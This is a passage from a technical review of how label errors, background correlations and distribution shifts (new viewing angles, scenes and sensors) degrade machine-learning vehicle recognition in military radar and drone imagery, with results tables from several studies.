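2. Each network calculates the loss for every image. For each vehicle type separately, the program fits two bell curves to the losses, one for labels that are probably right and a higher one for suspect labels.
3. An image keeps its label if it has at least a 60% probability of belonging to the lower curve. Otherwise the program deletes the label and keeps the image.
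4. Each network trains on the other's sorting, so that it doesn't just confirm its own mistakes. The networks' averaged predictions replace the deleted labels, with a correction that stops these guesses from piling up in a few classes.

CLSDF also gives the networks a physical description of 40 points that strongly reflect radar on each target. The next table compares accuracy at 40% noise. In Co-teaching, an older method, two networks pick low-loss examples for each other. CLSDF extends another method in the table, DivideMix. Co-learning combines training on labels with training on the images alone.

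| Method | 40% symmetric | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Co-teaching | 89.4% | 72.1% |
| DivideMix | 94.0% | 76.7% |
| Co-learning | 93.1% | 88.0% |
| CLSDF | 98.1% | 90.7% |

The older methods deal well with scattered errors, but two of the three do no better than ordinary training when similar vehicles are mislabeled as each other. At 20% asymmetric noise, seven of the eight earlier noise-robust methods in the comparison scored below ordinary training. A developer who applied one of them to an archive with a mild T-62/T-72 mix-up could easily end up with a worse model than ordinary training would produce.

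CLSDF seems to do better here partly because it uses extra radar information. Adding only the reflection points to DivideMix raised its score under 40% asymmetric noise from 76.7% to 84.2%. This makes sense because evidence from outside the image can separate two vehicles that look alike in it, but most drone video has no equivalent data.

In another experiment, Fu and colleagues trained networks on four vehicle types with 30% symmetric label noise, then tested them on variants of the T-72 and of the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle, that had not appeared in training. The networks scored 58.2% with ordinary training, 59.2% with DivideMix and 81.6% with CLSDF. The ordinary network misclassified about a quarter of the T-72 images as BMP-2s. Every network was trained with some wrong labels and tested on unfamiliar variants, so the results don't show how much each problem lowered the scores.

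The label errors in all these experiments were artificial. A program picked which labels to change, so a crisp image was as likely to get a wrong label as a blurred one. Methods that do well on artificial errors can do poorly on real ones. Penquitt and colleagues tried several programs for finding wrong labels on the real errors in their four datasets, and none beat a simple ranking of the detector's unexplained reports by confidence. On COCO, at its best setting, that ranking found only 51% of the errors, and 38% of its warnings were right. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that relabelling can also leave errors in place or introduce new ones.

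### Are military labelling errors random?

People who want to train on an archive as it stands can cite strong evidence that a large amount of data makes up for wrong labels. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) reports that a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, still read more than 90% of test digits correctly when 100 randomly labelled images were added for every correctly labelled one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was still 85% with ten random labels for every correct one. The paper suggests that random errors push the network's weights in different directions and roughly cancel out, while correct labels all push the same way. Errors biased towards particular classes did little extra harm, as long as the correct label stayed the most common by at least a small margin.

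The design favours that conclusion, though. Rolnick and colleagues kept the number of correct labels fixed and added wrong ones, whereas in an archive of a given size each wrong label replaces a correct one. They found that losing correct labels does more harm than adding wrong ones, and that noisier data needs more correct labels. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when random labels outnumbered them ten to one, and about 10,000 at fifty to one. Their wrong labels also never depended on what each image looked like.

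Labeling errors in operational data surely depend on the image, since people make more mistakes on distant, blurred or half-hidden vehicles. Researchers call such errors *instance-dependent*. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found that human annotators' mistakes on CIFAR-10 also vary with the image, in a way that simple artificial noise doesn't reproduce.

In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) degraded CIFAR-10 images with blur, grain, low contrast and other faults, had four models label the results, and trained new networks on those labels. For comparison, they used an existing set in which unreliable models had labelled clear images. Both sets in the table have wrong labels on about 47% of images, and the scores are for clean test images.

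| Source of the wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable labellers, clear images | 63% | 66% | 58% |
| Low-contrast images; network trains on clear versions | 59% | 43% | 45% |
| Low-contrast images; network trains on the same images | 51% | 22% | 22% |

The bottom row is the closest to a military archive, where the model trains on the same poor images that confused the annotator. Low contrast reduces a dog to little more than a silhouette, which looks like a black cat. The label "cat" is wrong but fits the image, so its loss is low and the noise-robust methods keep it. Such errors can also concentrate under one label. In the low-contrast set, only about a quarter of the images labelled "cat" showed cats. The labellers in this experiment were models, not people. At noise rates of 10–20%, the methods worked about as well as they do on other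 data, so an archive with few errors may escape the problem.

In video, an annotator may label a vehicle once, and tracking software then copies the label to every frame in which the vehicle appears. If the label is wrong, the archive gains hundreds of identical errors. These don't cancel out, and the network is trained on the same mistake from many angles. Because labels are copied this way, Ukraine's 5 million annotated frames contain far fewer than 5 million independent judgements.

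Some labelling errors in military data are probably close to random. A slip of the mouse at the end of a shift can affect any frame, and in a large archive a few per cent of such slips should do little harm. The evidence that models tolerate wrong labels covers these slips, but not hard cases, where annotators and the model fail for the same reasons, or false labels planted by an enemy, who would choose errors that don't cancel out. No armed force has published figures showing how common each kind of error is. A buyer of Enabled Intelligence's labelled footage from Ukraine, for instance, would want to know the error rate for each class and how it changes with distance and image quality.

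### When the test labels are wrong too

Rolnick and colleagues scored their networks on clean test labels and stress that developers still need test sets vetted by experts. In an operational archive, the test labels often come from the same people and tools as the training labels.

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on a test with two possible answers, vehicle or no vehicle, and a tenth of the test labels are wrong, independently of the model's errors. The model scores a point when it and the label are both right, which happens in 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of cases. It also scores when both are wrong, since with only two answers they must then agree, which adds 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. Its measured accuracy is therefore 86%. A perfect model would score 90%, so the test understates both models' accuracy but still ranks them correctly.

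The test can rank models in the wrong order when one of them shares the annotators' mistakes. A model that copied the annotators exactly would score 100% on this test but be right only 90% of the time, while a perfect model would score 90%. A developer who trusted the test would field the less accurate model.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found a milder form of this in practice. They used software to flag suspicious test labels in ten widely used datasets and had five people judge each flagged example they checked. At least 3.3% of the test labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Most of the errors were systematic. On the mislabelled images, larger networks predicted the wrong label more often than smaller ones did, and the correct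 label less often. Correcting the labels didn't change the overall rankings in the two datasets where they checked, but they calculated that if the share of mislabelled ImageNet examples rose by only 6%, a small network would score higher than a larger one on corrected labels.

Objects missing from the labels can distort a detector's score much more. Penquitt and colleagues scored detectors on KITTI with the original labels and again with their own more complete labels. The mean average precision of a detector trained on KITTI's original labels fell from 78.5 to 27.3 out of 100. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that finds objects from a text description, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and overtook it. Some of this reflects KITTI's rules about which areas to ignore, and rankings on the other datasets were largely stable. But the trained detector had apparently learned what KITTI's annotators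 tended to label, which raised its score on the original test.

Small errors in box position can also change a detector's score by more than the improvements developers are trying to measure. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) added realistic position errors to the test boxes of a driving dataset, and a leading detector's scores fell by more than the margin by which it had beaten the previous leader.

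Collecting more test examples generally doesn't remove the bias from wrong labels. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) makes this point about calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. A majority vote among annotators may not remove the bias either, because five analysts who look at the same blurred image can all make the same mistake.

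In target recognition, recall is the figure most at risk. In another invented example, test footage shows 100 enemy vehicles, but annotators labelled only the 80 easiest to see. A detector finds 64 of those 80 and 4 of the 20 that the annotators missed. Its measured recall is 64 out of 80, or 80%, but its true recall is 68%. The test also counts the 4 unlabelled vehicles it found as false alarms, although they were among the hardest to see, so a developer who tunes the detector to improve its score will train it to stop reporting them.

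## Does the model recognise the vehicle or its background?

Even if every label is correct, a model can learn to recognise a vehicle's setting instead of the vehicle. This can happen when most of an archive's images of a vehicle type come from one place, season or mission, because recognising the setting is then enough to give the right answer. The link between vehicle and setting is a *spurious correlation*, meaning it holds in the collected data but not elsewhere.

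### How a background becomes a clue

In a hypothetical archive of 1,000 howitzer images and 1,000 truck images, 900 of the howitzer images show the gun by a tree line, where its crew has hidden it, and 900 of the truck images show the truck on an open road. A network that ignored the vehicles and answered "howitzer" whenever there were trees would be right 90% of the time. A network learns this rule quickly, because a tree line fills much of the frame while the vehicle may be only a few pixels wide. After that, it has to learn to use the vehicle itself mainly from the 200 images that break the rule. If the test images come from the same archive, the rule works on them too, and the developer sees a good score.

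Methods for finding wrong labels offer no protection, because here the labels are correct and the background makes them easy to fit.

Some background clues are sensible. Howitzers are hidden in tree lines more often than trucks are, and a human analyst takes that into account. But the analyst knows why the clue works and will ignore it when a howitzer is driving down a road. Other clues are accidents of how the footage was collected. If one unit hunts artillery with its own model of drone, that drone's colour balance or on-screen text will correlate with artillery throughout the archive.

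The best-known example of a model learning the background instead of the vehicle is probably not true. In the usual version, the US Army trained a network to find tanks in photographs, but it failed on new pictures. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and all the empty ones on sunny days, so the network had learned the weather. Lones (2021) tells the story as a legend in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, and Gwern collects many contradictory versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* but found no primary source. Gwern traces the story to a meeting in the early 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested that a tank-finding network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones, though nobody seems to have shown that he was right. A better-documented case in the essay is an older type of image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright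 watermark.

Gwern accepts that datasets can mislead networks but thinks the tank story exaggerates the danger. Developers now usually start with a network already trained on a large, varied photo collection. They also shift, flip and brighten the training images so that the network can't rely on crude clues such as overall brightness. These are fair reasons for doubt, and testing a modern network with these protections would settle the matter.

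### Blanking out the vehicle

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, did this on the two radar collections, MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR. The network was ConvNeXt-Small, which had already learned from ordinary photographs. Shaya evened out the contrast of each image and shifted and flipped the training images. The experiment went as follows:

1. Train the network on whole images and measure its accuracy on test images.
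2. In every training and test image, set a square over the vehicle to zero. The square is the same size for every vehicle in a collection, so it doesn't give away how big the vehicle was.
3. Train the network afresh on these images without vehicles, and test it on images without vehicles.
4. Do the reverse: keep the square, blank out everything around it, and train and test again.
5. Where vehicles aren't centred, train once more on nothing but the position of the blank square, in case the position alone reveals the vehicle type.

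If the background held no information about the vehicle, the network in step 3 could only guess.

| | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the blank square covered all but a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and the network still identified the missing vehicle nearly three times out of four. On ATRNet-STAR, its accuracy was 25 times the rate expected from guessing. The position of the square explains little of this, since a network given only the position scored 5.2%. Although the vehicle alone is enough for a high score on both collections, a network can still score far above chance without it.

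The background images may still contain traces of the vehicle. At a depression angle of 15°, a vehicle 2 metres high casts a radar shadow about 7.5 metres long. The square on ATRNet-STAR is about 10 to 12 metres across, so the end of the shadow will sometimes extend beyond it and reveal something about the vehicle's shape. This probably accounts for only part of the score, because on MSTAR, widening the square from 64 to 96 pixels hid far more of any shadow but lowered the network's score by less than two points.

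The clue more likely comes from how people collect such data. The team parks a vehicle, flies the radar around it and takes many images, all of which show the same patch of ground. Liu and colleagues moved the vehicles in their city and factory scenes, but not often, because each move took time and money. Their radar also recorded four polarisations (combinations of the radio waves' orientation when sent and received), so each pass produced several images of the same ground. Their standard test divides the images at random between training and testing, so the test images can show a patch of ground that the network has already learned to associate with one vehicle.

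None of this is due to faulty labelling. Fourteen labellers and two inspectors worked on ATRNet-STAR's annotations for about four months. The team criticised MSTAR for a "pseudo-correlation between target and background", which several members had measured two years earlier. They chose five kinds of scene for ATRNet-STAR partly to avoid this correlation, but it appeared there too.

### How much credit does the ground deserve?

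A network trained only on background will learn to use it as fully as it can, so its results don't show how much an ordinary network, trained on whole images, depends on background. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) addressed this question for MSTAR with *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of teamwork fairly among the players.

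The players here are three regions of the image: the target, its shadow and the clutter, which is everything else. The proceeds are the score that the network gives to the correct vehicle type. Li and colleagues covered up regions with faint noise and recorded the score for each combination. A region's credit is the amount it adds to the score when it is uncovered, averaged over all the orders in which one could uncover the three. If *v* is the score with the listed regions visible, the clutter's credit is

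⅓[*v*(clutter) − *v*(nothing)] + ⅙[*v*(target, clutter) − *v*(target)] + ⅙[*v*(shadow, clutter) − *v*(shadow)] + ⅓[*v*(all three) − *v*(target, shadow)].

Suppose uncovering the clutter adds 3 points to the score when nothing else is visible, 5 when only the target is, 3 when only the shadow is, and 5 when both are. Weighting these gains by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 gives the clutter a credit of 1 + 0.83 + 0.5 + 1.67 = 4 points. If the whole image scores 12 points and a blank one scores 0, the clutter gets a third of the credit.

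Across eight networks, clutter received between 27% and almost 50% of the credit. Its share was lowest in AM-CNN, a network designed for radar images, and highest in ConvNeXtTiny, a smaller relative of the network that Shaya used. In ConvNeXtTiny, the target itself received only 27%. The two networks had nearly the same test accuracy, 97.2% for AM-CNN and 98.2% for ConvNeXtTiny, so accuracy alone could not show which one relied more on clutter. The exact shares depend on what the experimenter puts in place of a covered region, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

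Li and colleagues also found that part of the networks' reliance on the background came from its brightness. The height, density and wetness of the grass in MSTAR affect how brightly it reflects radar. Each vehicle type therefore had a typical ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness, and that ratio was similar in the training and test images. When they randomly changed the brightness of the ground to break this link, the networks relied less on the ground. The larger networks still used it, apparently by recognising its texture.

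File conversion can create the same kind of clue. *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined the ready-made JPEG versions of MSTAR, which are meant for display but often used for training. In some of them, the ground around the BRDM-2, an armoured scout car, is much brighter than the ground around the 2S1 howitzer. A network trained on the JPEGs reached 97.2% accuracy, but only 65.3% on test images made from the raw data with balanced contrast. Training on balanced images gave 88.5%, which is presumably closer to what the network could achieve by recognising the vehicles themselves. An archive built up over several generations of drones, encoders and servers could contain many such differences.

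### The same vehicles on new ground

A background clue does no harm as long as the background stays the same. ATRNet-STAR has an official test in which the background changes. Networks train on images from sandstone and bare soil and are tested on images from a city, a factory and woodland. Shaya repeated the blanking experiment on this split.

| What the network gets | Held-out images from the training scenes | New scenes |
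|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In all three new scenes, the network that saw the whole image did worse than the one that saw only the vehicle. The background had previously helped recognition, but now it made recognition worse. The background-only score fell from 75.6% to 6.9%, which also suggests that most of the background clue was specific to particular places and did not come from stray shadows.

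Removing the background recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost, so background clues cannot be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues point out that buildings and trees hide parts of the vehicles and that echoes from tall objects can fall on top of them in the image. Masking cannot restore parts that the radar didn't record. But the 8 points may understate the effect of the ground. The typical vehicle's box measures 45 by 45 pixels and the square measures 80 by 80, so about two thirds of a "vehicle only" image is still ground.

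Liu and colleagues obtained similarly low scores in the same test, from 12.9% to 33.6% across eight networks that use only the brightness of the radar image. Two methods that also use the phase of the radar signal scored 26.1% and 29.7%. The best score, 33.6%, came from HDANet, which is trained to separate the target from its surroundings. HDANet had scored only 89.1% on the ordinary random split, where SARATR-X led with 96.4%, followed by ConvNeXt with 96.0%. Those two fell to 19.5% and 16.5% on new ground. A developer who chose a network by its random-split score would therefore have passed over the one that performed best on new ground.

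Detectors, which had to find the vehicles as well as name them, did little better. Their mean average precision ranged from 83.5 to 95.5 on familiar scenes and from 20.4 to 37.2 on new ones. SARATR-X scored highest on the familiar scenes and lowest on the new ones.

SARATR-X is a *foundation model*, a large network that learns general features from a big collection of data before anyone adapts it to a task. It learned from about 180,000 radar images by filling in hidden patches, while ConvNeXt learned from photographs. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, 6 and 4 points more than ConvNeXt, although the two were almost level on whole images. One might expect the opposite from a network trained on radar images. Shaya concludes that pretraining on radar images made the network rely on the background more, but the experiment shows only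 that SARATR-X classifies better than ConvNeXt from the background alone. Shaya suggests that filling in patches may have taught it the texture of terrain, but hasn't tested this. The experiment covered one radar foundation model and one way of adapting it, so the result is a reason to test other such models but doesn't show that they all behave this way.

These results may not fully carry over to a military system. Shaya worked alone, mostly with one network, on small cropped images that each contain a single vehicle. But the MSTAR result agrees with two decades of earlier work, and the scene-change scores fall within the range that Liu and colleagues found, so neither depends on Shaya's experiment alone. The data are a larger limitation, because MSTAR has military vehicles but hardly any change of ground, while ATRNet-STAR has changes of ground but only civilian vehicles. A tank may be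 easier to tell from a truck in a new place than one make of van from another, in which case the fall from 96.8% to 22.8% overstates the drop for a simple military classifier. The comparison between whole images and vehicle-only images is less affected by how hard the vehicles are to tell apart, because both networks had to classify the same 40 vehicles.

### Infrared and ordinary cameras

Most drone footage is optical or infrared, and there is less evidence for these types of image. Arif, Yong and Mahalanobis (2022), in *Background Invariant Classification on Infrared Imagery by Data Efficient Training*, used 116,640 computer-generated infrared images of a tank, a truck and an armoured personnel carrier. They made heatmaps showing which parts of an image contributed most to the network's answer. In one image of a tank that the network had classified correctly, much of the highlighted area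 was terrain.

Four types of network scored between 67% and 75% with ordinary training. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain colours, the scores fell to between 62% and 70%. One network lost about ten points and another lost almost nothing. The effect is much smaller than in the radar results, but a plain colour may be an easy background to handle, since it contains nothing that resembles a vehicle or familiar terrain.

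The effect can be large for photographs of everyday objects. Arif and colleagues cite an experiment by Sehwag and others in which a network's accuracy fell from 75% to 46% when the backgrounds changed but the objects stayed the same. The network could also still name many objects after the experimenters had removed them from the picture. Project Maven's trouble with snow fits this pattern, but the background may not explain it, because snow changes how the vehicle looks as well as the ground.

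### Ways to weaken the clue

The most direct remedy is to change the backgrounds during training. Geng and colleagues cut the MSTAR vehicles and their shadows out of the images and pasted them onto other ground from the same radar campaign, with trees, roads, streams and small buildings. Networks trained on the original images scored between 50% and 60% on these composites. When the training images were also given new backgrounds, taken from a separate pool, accuracy rose above 90%. With two versions of each training image, accuracy returned to about its level on the original test. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) describes a further step, *contrastive feature alignment*, which penalises the network during training if its internal features change when the ground around the vehicle does.

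A composite is an easier test than an image of a vehicle in a real wood, because a pasted tree doesn't hide any of the vehicle. Swapping backgrounds also requires an outline of every vehicle, as does the *split training* that Arif and colleagues propose. They first train one network on images without backgrounds, then train a second to produce the same internal signals from the full images. Finally, they train the second network's last layers to name the vehicle. With a good choice of layer, split training raised the best infrared score to 93%, and to 96% on the plain backgrounds. But annotators of drone video mostly draw boxes, and tracing outlines takes much longer.

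Jang, Cho and Kim (2025), in *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion*, try to have a network separate target from clutter in each radar image without being given outlines. On ATRNet-STAR's standard split, the regions it found scored about 37% on a measure of overlap with the true regions, compared with 32% for the best older method. A network trained on such regions would still have plenty of ground in its training images.

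Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, leave the images unchanged and add a term to the training objective meant to reduce the weight given to background features. They report better accuracy on MSTAR. They also found that networks did worse on MSTAR the more ground the images included, whereas Shaya's network did slightly better with the whole image than with the vehicle alone. Either way, MSTAR is a poor test of a remedy, because its test vehicles stand on much the same grass as its training vehicles. A method that stopped a network from relying on the background could even reduce its accuracy there. The scene-change split of ATRNet-STAR is a fairer test, and the best published score for it in either Shaya or Liu and colleagues is only about one in three.

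Curation can weaken the link between vehicle type and background before training begins. A force can count the places, dates, units and cameras that each vehicle type's images come from, then add or remove footage until no setting appears with only one type. It can also repeat Shaya's experiment on its own archive, which could serve as a check before release. This needs only the bounding boxes it already has and two extra training runs.

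Operational archives have an advantage over research collections in the variety of their backgrounds. Ukraine's thousands of drone crews must have filmed common Russian vehicles on many kinds of ground, which makes any one background a less reliable clue to the vehicle's identity. The advantage disappears for rare equipment. If crews filmed an air defence system on only three flights, the archive has at most a few backgrounds for it, even if those flights produced 10,000 frames.

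## What happens when the sensor, viewing angle or enemy equipment changes?

Images in the field can differ from those in the archive in more than their background. The camera may be new, the drone may fly lower, or the enemy may have welded steel cages over its tanks. Any difference between the training data and the conditions in which people use the model is a *distribution shift*. Careful labelling doesn't prevent it, because an archive holds only what sensors have already recorded.

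### What can shift

Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct answer, and P(*x*, *y*) the probability that they occur together. A distribution shift means that P(*x*, *y*) differs between training and use. P(*x*, *y*) equals both P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*) and P(*y*) × P(*x* | *y*), where the bar means "given". In either product, one factor can change while the other stays the same.

| What changes | In symbols | Military example |
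|---|---|---|
| The inputs | P(*x*) changes, P(*y* \| *x*) stays | A new camera shows the same vehicles with different colours and sharpness |
| How common each class is | P(*y*) changes, P(*x* \| *y*) stays | A new front has fewer tanks and more trucks |
| What an appearance means | P(*y* \| *x*) changes | A metal box in a field used to be a shed and is now often a tank under an anti-drone cage |

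A change in class proportions is the easiest to correct. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of tanks and trucks gives a blurred vehicle an 80% probability of being a tank, or odds of 4 to 1. On a front with nine trucks for every tank, the odds become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%, and "truck" is the better answer. A developer who knows the new proportions can make this correction without retraining the model. The same method doesn't work for the cages, because the model learns the wrong answer from the old footage. Real changes usually combine several kinds of change, and a caged tank also produces images unlike any in the archive.

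### How much a new angle costs

The radar dataset ATRNet-STAR has images from four depression angles, so it can be used to measure how much accuracy drops when the viewing angle changes. Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of these angles and tested each network at the remaining angles. Each network got 230 images per vehicle type, divided equally among its training angles, so adding an angle never added data. The table shows the accuracy of the networks trained at a single angle, compared with 2.5% for random guessing.

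| Trained at | Tested at 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 88.0% | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | 87.8% | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | 89.2% | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | 82.8% |

Across all combinations, mean accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. More training angles didn't help. At a 15° gap, networks with one, two and three training angles averaged 57.9%, 57.5% and 56.3%. For a test at 45°, training at 30° alone gave 71.0%, and adding images from 60° gave 71.3%. Adding images from 15° instead lowered the score to 63.9%, because they replaced more useful images from 30°. Shaya points out that extra angles might help a developer who has plenty of data at each one.

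The geometry of radar images is a likely explanation. A vehicle of height *h* seen at depression angle *θ* casts a shadow of length *h*/tan *θ*. If the vehicle is 2 metres high, its shadow is about 7.5 metres long at 15°, 3.5 at 30°, 2 at 45° and 1.2 at 60°. The echo from the roof also returns before the echo from the ground below it, so the roof appears too close to the radar by *h* × tan *θ*. This effect, called layover, grows from about half a metre at 15° to 3.5 metres at 60°. Shadows therefore change most between the shallow angles and layover changes most between the steep ones, which fits the good results between 30° and 45°. Shaya suspects effects of this kind but hasn't tested them.

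Adding training images from one viewing angle seems to improve accuracy only at nearby angles. In the official test by Liu and colleagues, networks train on all the images from 15°, about 610 per vehicle type. Shaya's network trained on fewer than half as many. Liu's ConvNeXt scored 63.2% at 30°, nearly nine points above Shaya's network, but at 60° it scored 21.3% to Shaya's 22.4%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in other ways.

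### Which radar changes strong models can handle

Liu and colleagues also tested changes in the radar image's band, polarisation and azimuth. The *band* is the range of radio frequencies. Their X-band radar has a wavelength of about 3 centimetres and their Ku-band radar about 2. The *azimuth* is the side of the vehicle that faces the radar. The table shows the two networks that did best on the ordinary random split.

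| Change between training and test | Training images | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 68,091 | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| X band to Ku band | 27,711 | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Ku band to X band | about 27,700 | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| One polarisation to the other three | 24,361 | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle of 15° to steeper angles | 24,361 | 43.1% | 39.9% |
| Azimuths of 0–60° to all others | 18,636 | 21.1% | 26.4% |

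Liu and colleagues conclude that these two networks handle a new band or polarisation very effectively, but say they have found no good method for new angles or scenes. A vision transformer (ViT) had the best azimuth score among ten networks, at only 29.0%. Smaller training sets explain part of the drop in scores from the random split, but not why scores halve between the polarisation and depression-angle tests, because those two training sets are the same size.

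Accuracy at new azimuths also depends on which side of the vehicle was missing from the training data. ViT scored 44.4% between 300° and 360° but 20.3% between 240° and 300°. Most vehicles are roughly symmetrical, so a view from just left of the nose resembles the training views from just right of it, whereas a view of the flank doesn't. Operational footage may well have similar gaps, because a force that flies mainly over its own side of the front will film many vehicles from the front and few from behind.

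The band and polarisation scores probably overstate how well a network would work with a new radar. The radar that collected the images recorded all four polarisations on each pass, so nearly every test image has a counterpart in the training set showing the same vehicle on the same ground from the same direction. A network that relied on the ground to identify the vehicle could still score well.

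Ship recognition is a harder test because the radar, the ships and the sea all change. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) used two image collections from different satellites, one with a resolution of about 20 metres and the other about 1.5 metres. They kept six pretrained networks fixed, trained a small classifier on top of each to recognise cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats in one collection, and then tested it on the other. After training on the coarser images, the classifier built on the network Prithvi correctly classified 64.5% of the sharper ones. But it recognised 99.8% of the cargo ships and none of the tankers or fishing boats, so its overall score matched the share of cargo ships in the test. Its accuracy averaged over the three classes was 33.3%, the same as guessing. When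 the classifiers were trained on the sharper images and tested on the coarser ones, the best of the six reached 45.6% on that measure.

### When only some vehicles have images at the new angle

An archive rarely lacks an angle altogether. It is more likely to have common vehicles at most angles and rare ones at only a few. Shaya simulated this as follows:

1. Choose two depression angles, A and B.
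2. Give 30 vehicle types 115 training images at each angle.
3. Give the other 10 types all 230 of their images at angle A, so that they are missing at B.
4. Test the network at B, and repeat with different groups of 10 until every type has been missing once.

The table compares the missing types with the earlier experiment, in which no type had images at the test angle.

| Angle A → B | No type has images at B | Missing types | Types with images at B | Missing types' images given the name of a type seen at B |
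|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

At the 45° gap, accuracy on the missing types fell from 22.4% to 9.0% because the other types had gained training images at the test angle. About 98% of the wrong answers were types with training images at that angle, compared with 75% if the errors had been spread evenly. The cause resembles the background problem. Every training image taken at 60° showed one of the same 30 types, so the network learned to treat the look of a steep image as evidence for those types and against the other 10.

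The average hides this. If each type supplied the same number of test images, accuracy over all 40 types would rise from 22% to about 54%, and a developer would reasonably conclude that the new images had helped, although they helped with only 30 types. If the missing types include an air defence system that crews have filmed only from high altitude, a drone that films it from low altitude may identify it as a truck. Shaya tested three pairs of angles on civilian vehicles in radar images, so nobody yet knows how large the effect is in drone video.

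### Why the model doesn't answer "unknown"

A standard classifier has no such answer available. It calculates a score *z* for each vehicle type on its list and converts the scores to probabilities with a formula called *softmax*, in which the probability of type *k* is

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*_K)].

The probabilities always add up to 100% over the listed types. Suppose a clear image of a T-72 scores 8 for "T-72", 5 for "BMP-2" and 4 for "truck". Softmax gives "T-72" a probability of 94%. Now suppose an unfamiliar vehicle fits all three types badly and scores −5, −8 and −9. "T-72" again gets 94%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, which are the same in both cases.

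A detector reports only objects that score above a threshold, so it often misses unfamiliar vehicles. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment by Oksuz and others in which a detector trained on one set of driving images was tested on another. With the threshold its developers had chosen using familiar data, most of its errors were missed objects, which an operator can't easily notice.

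A developer can have the software answer "unknown" whenever its highest probability is low. Awais and colleagues tested whether uncertainty scores could be used to detect unknown ships by removing one ship class at a time from training. They measured how often a random ship from the removed class scored as more uncertain than a random familiar one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Even with the best of the six networks for each case, scores based on softmax ranged from 42% to 75% across the six combinations of class and collection. In three of those cases, the unknown ships tended to get more confident answers than the familiar ones.

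Another approach measures how far an image's internal features are from the average for the nearest known class, and ignores the probabilities. This beat softmax in four of the six cases. For tankers, it reached 88% in the sharper collection but only 48% in the coarser one. A force couldn't know in advance which result to expect, since it would have no examples of the unknown vehicle to test.

Confidence scores can also mislead when every vehicle is on the list. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) warns that shifted data often makes models overconfident. Models can also be underconfident. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of how detectors cope with new conditions, the error in confidence can vary with an object's class and size, and it is hard to correct without labelled examples from the new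 conditions.

Correcting a detector's confidence scores doesn't restore its lost accuracy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* cites an experiment on street scenes with added fog, in which recalibration improved the confidence scores but the detector still located objects less accurately. For radar, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists developing models that flag unfamiliar inputs as a goal for future research.

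Shaya suggests a check that doesn't depend on confidence. The software usually knows the sensor's angle, so it can look up the nearest training angle for each candidate vehicle type and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This works only if the archive kept its metadata and an analyst can be reached, which isn't possible for a drone that picks its own target while its link is jammed.

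### Cameras, weather and camouflage

Similar losses appear in infrared video from drones. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO trained a vehicle detector on three public infrared collections. It reached a mean average precision of 63.3 out of 100 on held-out images. They then tested it on two new collections. One looked similar to the training data, while the other was filmed from 5 to 20 metres up, much lower than the 80 to 120 metres of most training images. The table shows the results of adding different data to the training set.

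| Added to the training data | Similar collection | Low-flying collection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Greyscale photographs from the new collection | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Artificial infrared images made from those photographs (best version) | 60.1 | 40.6 |
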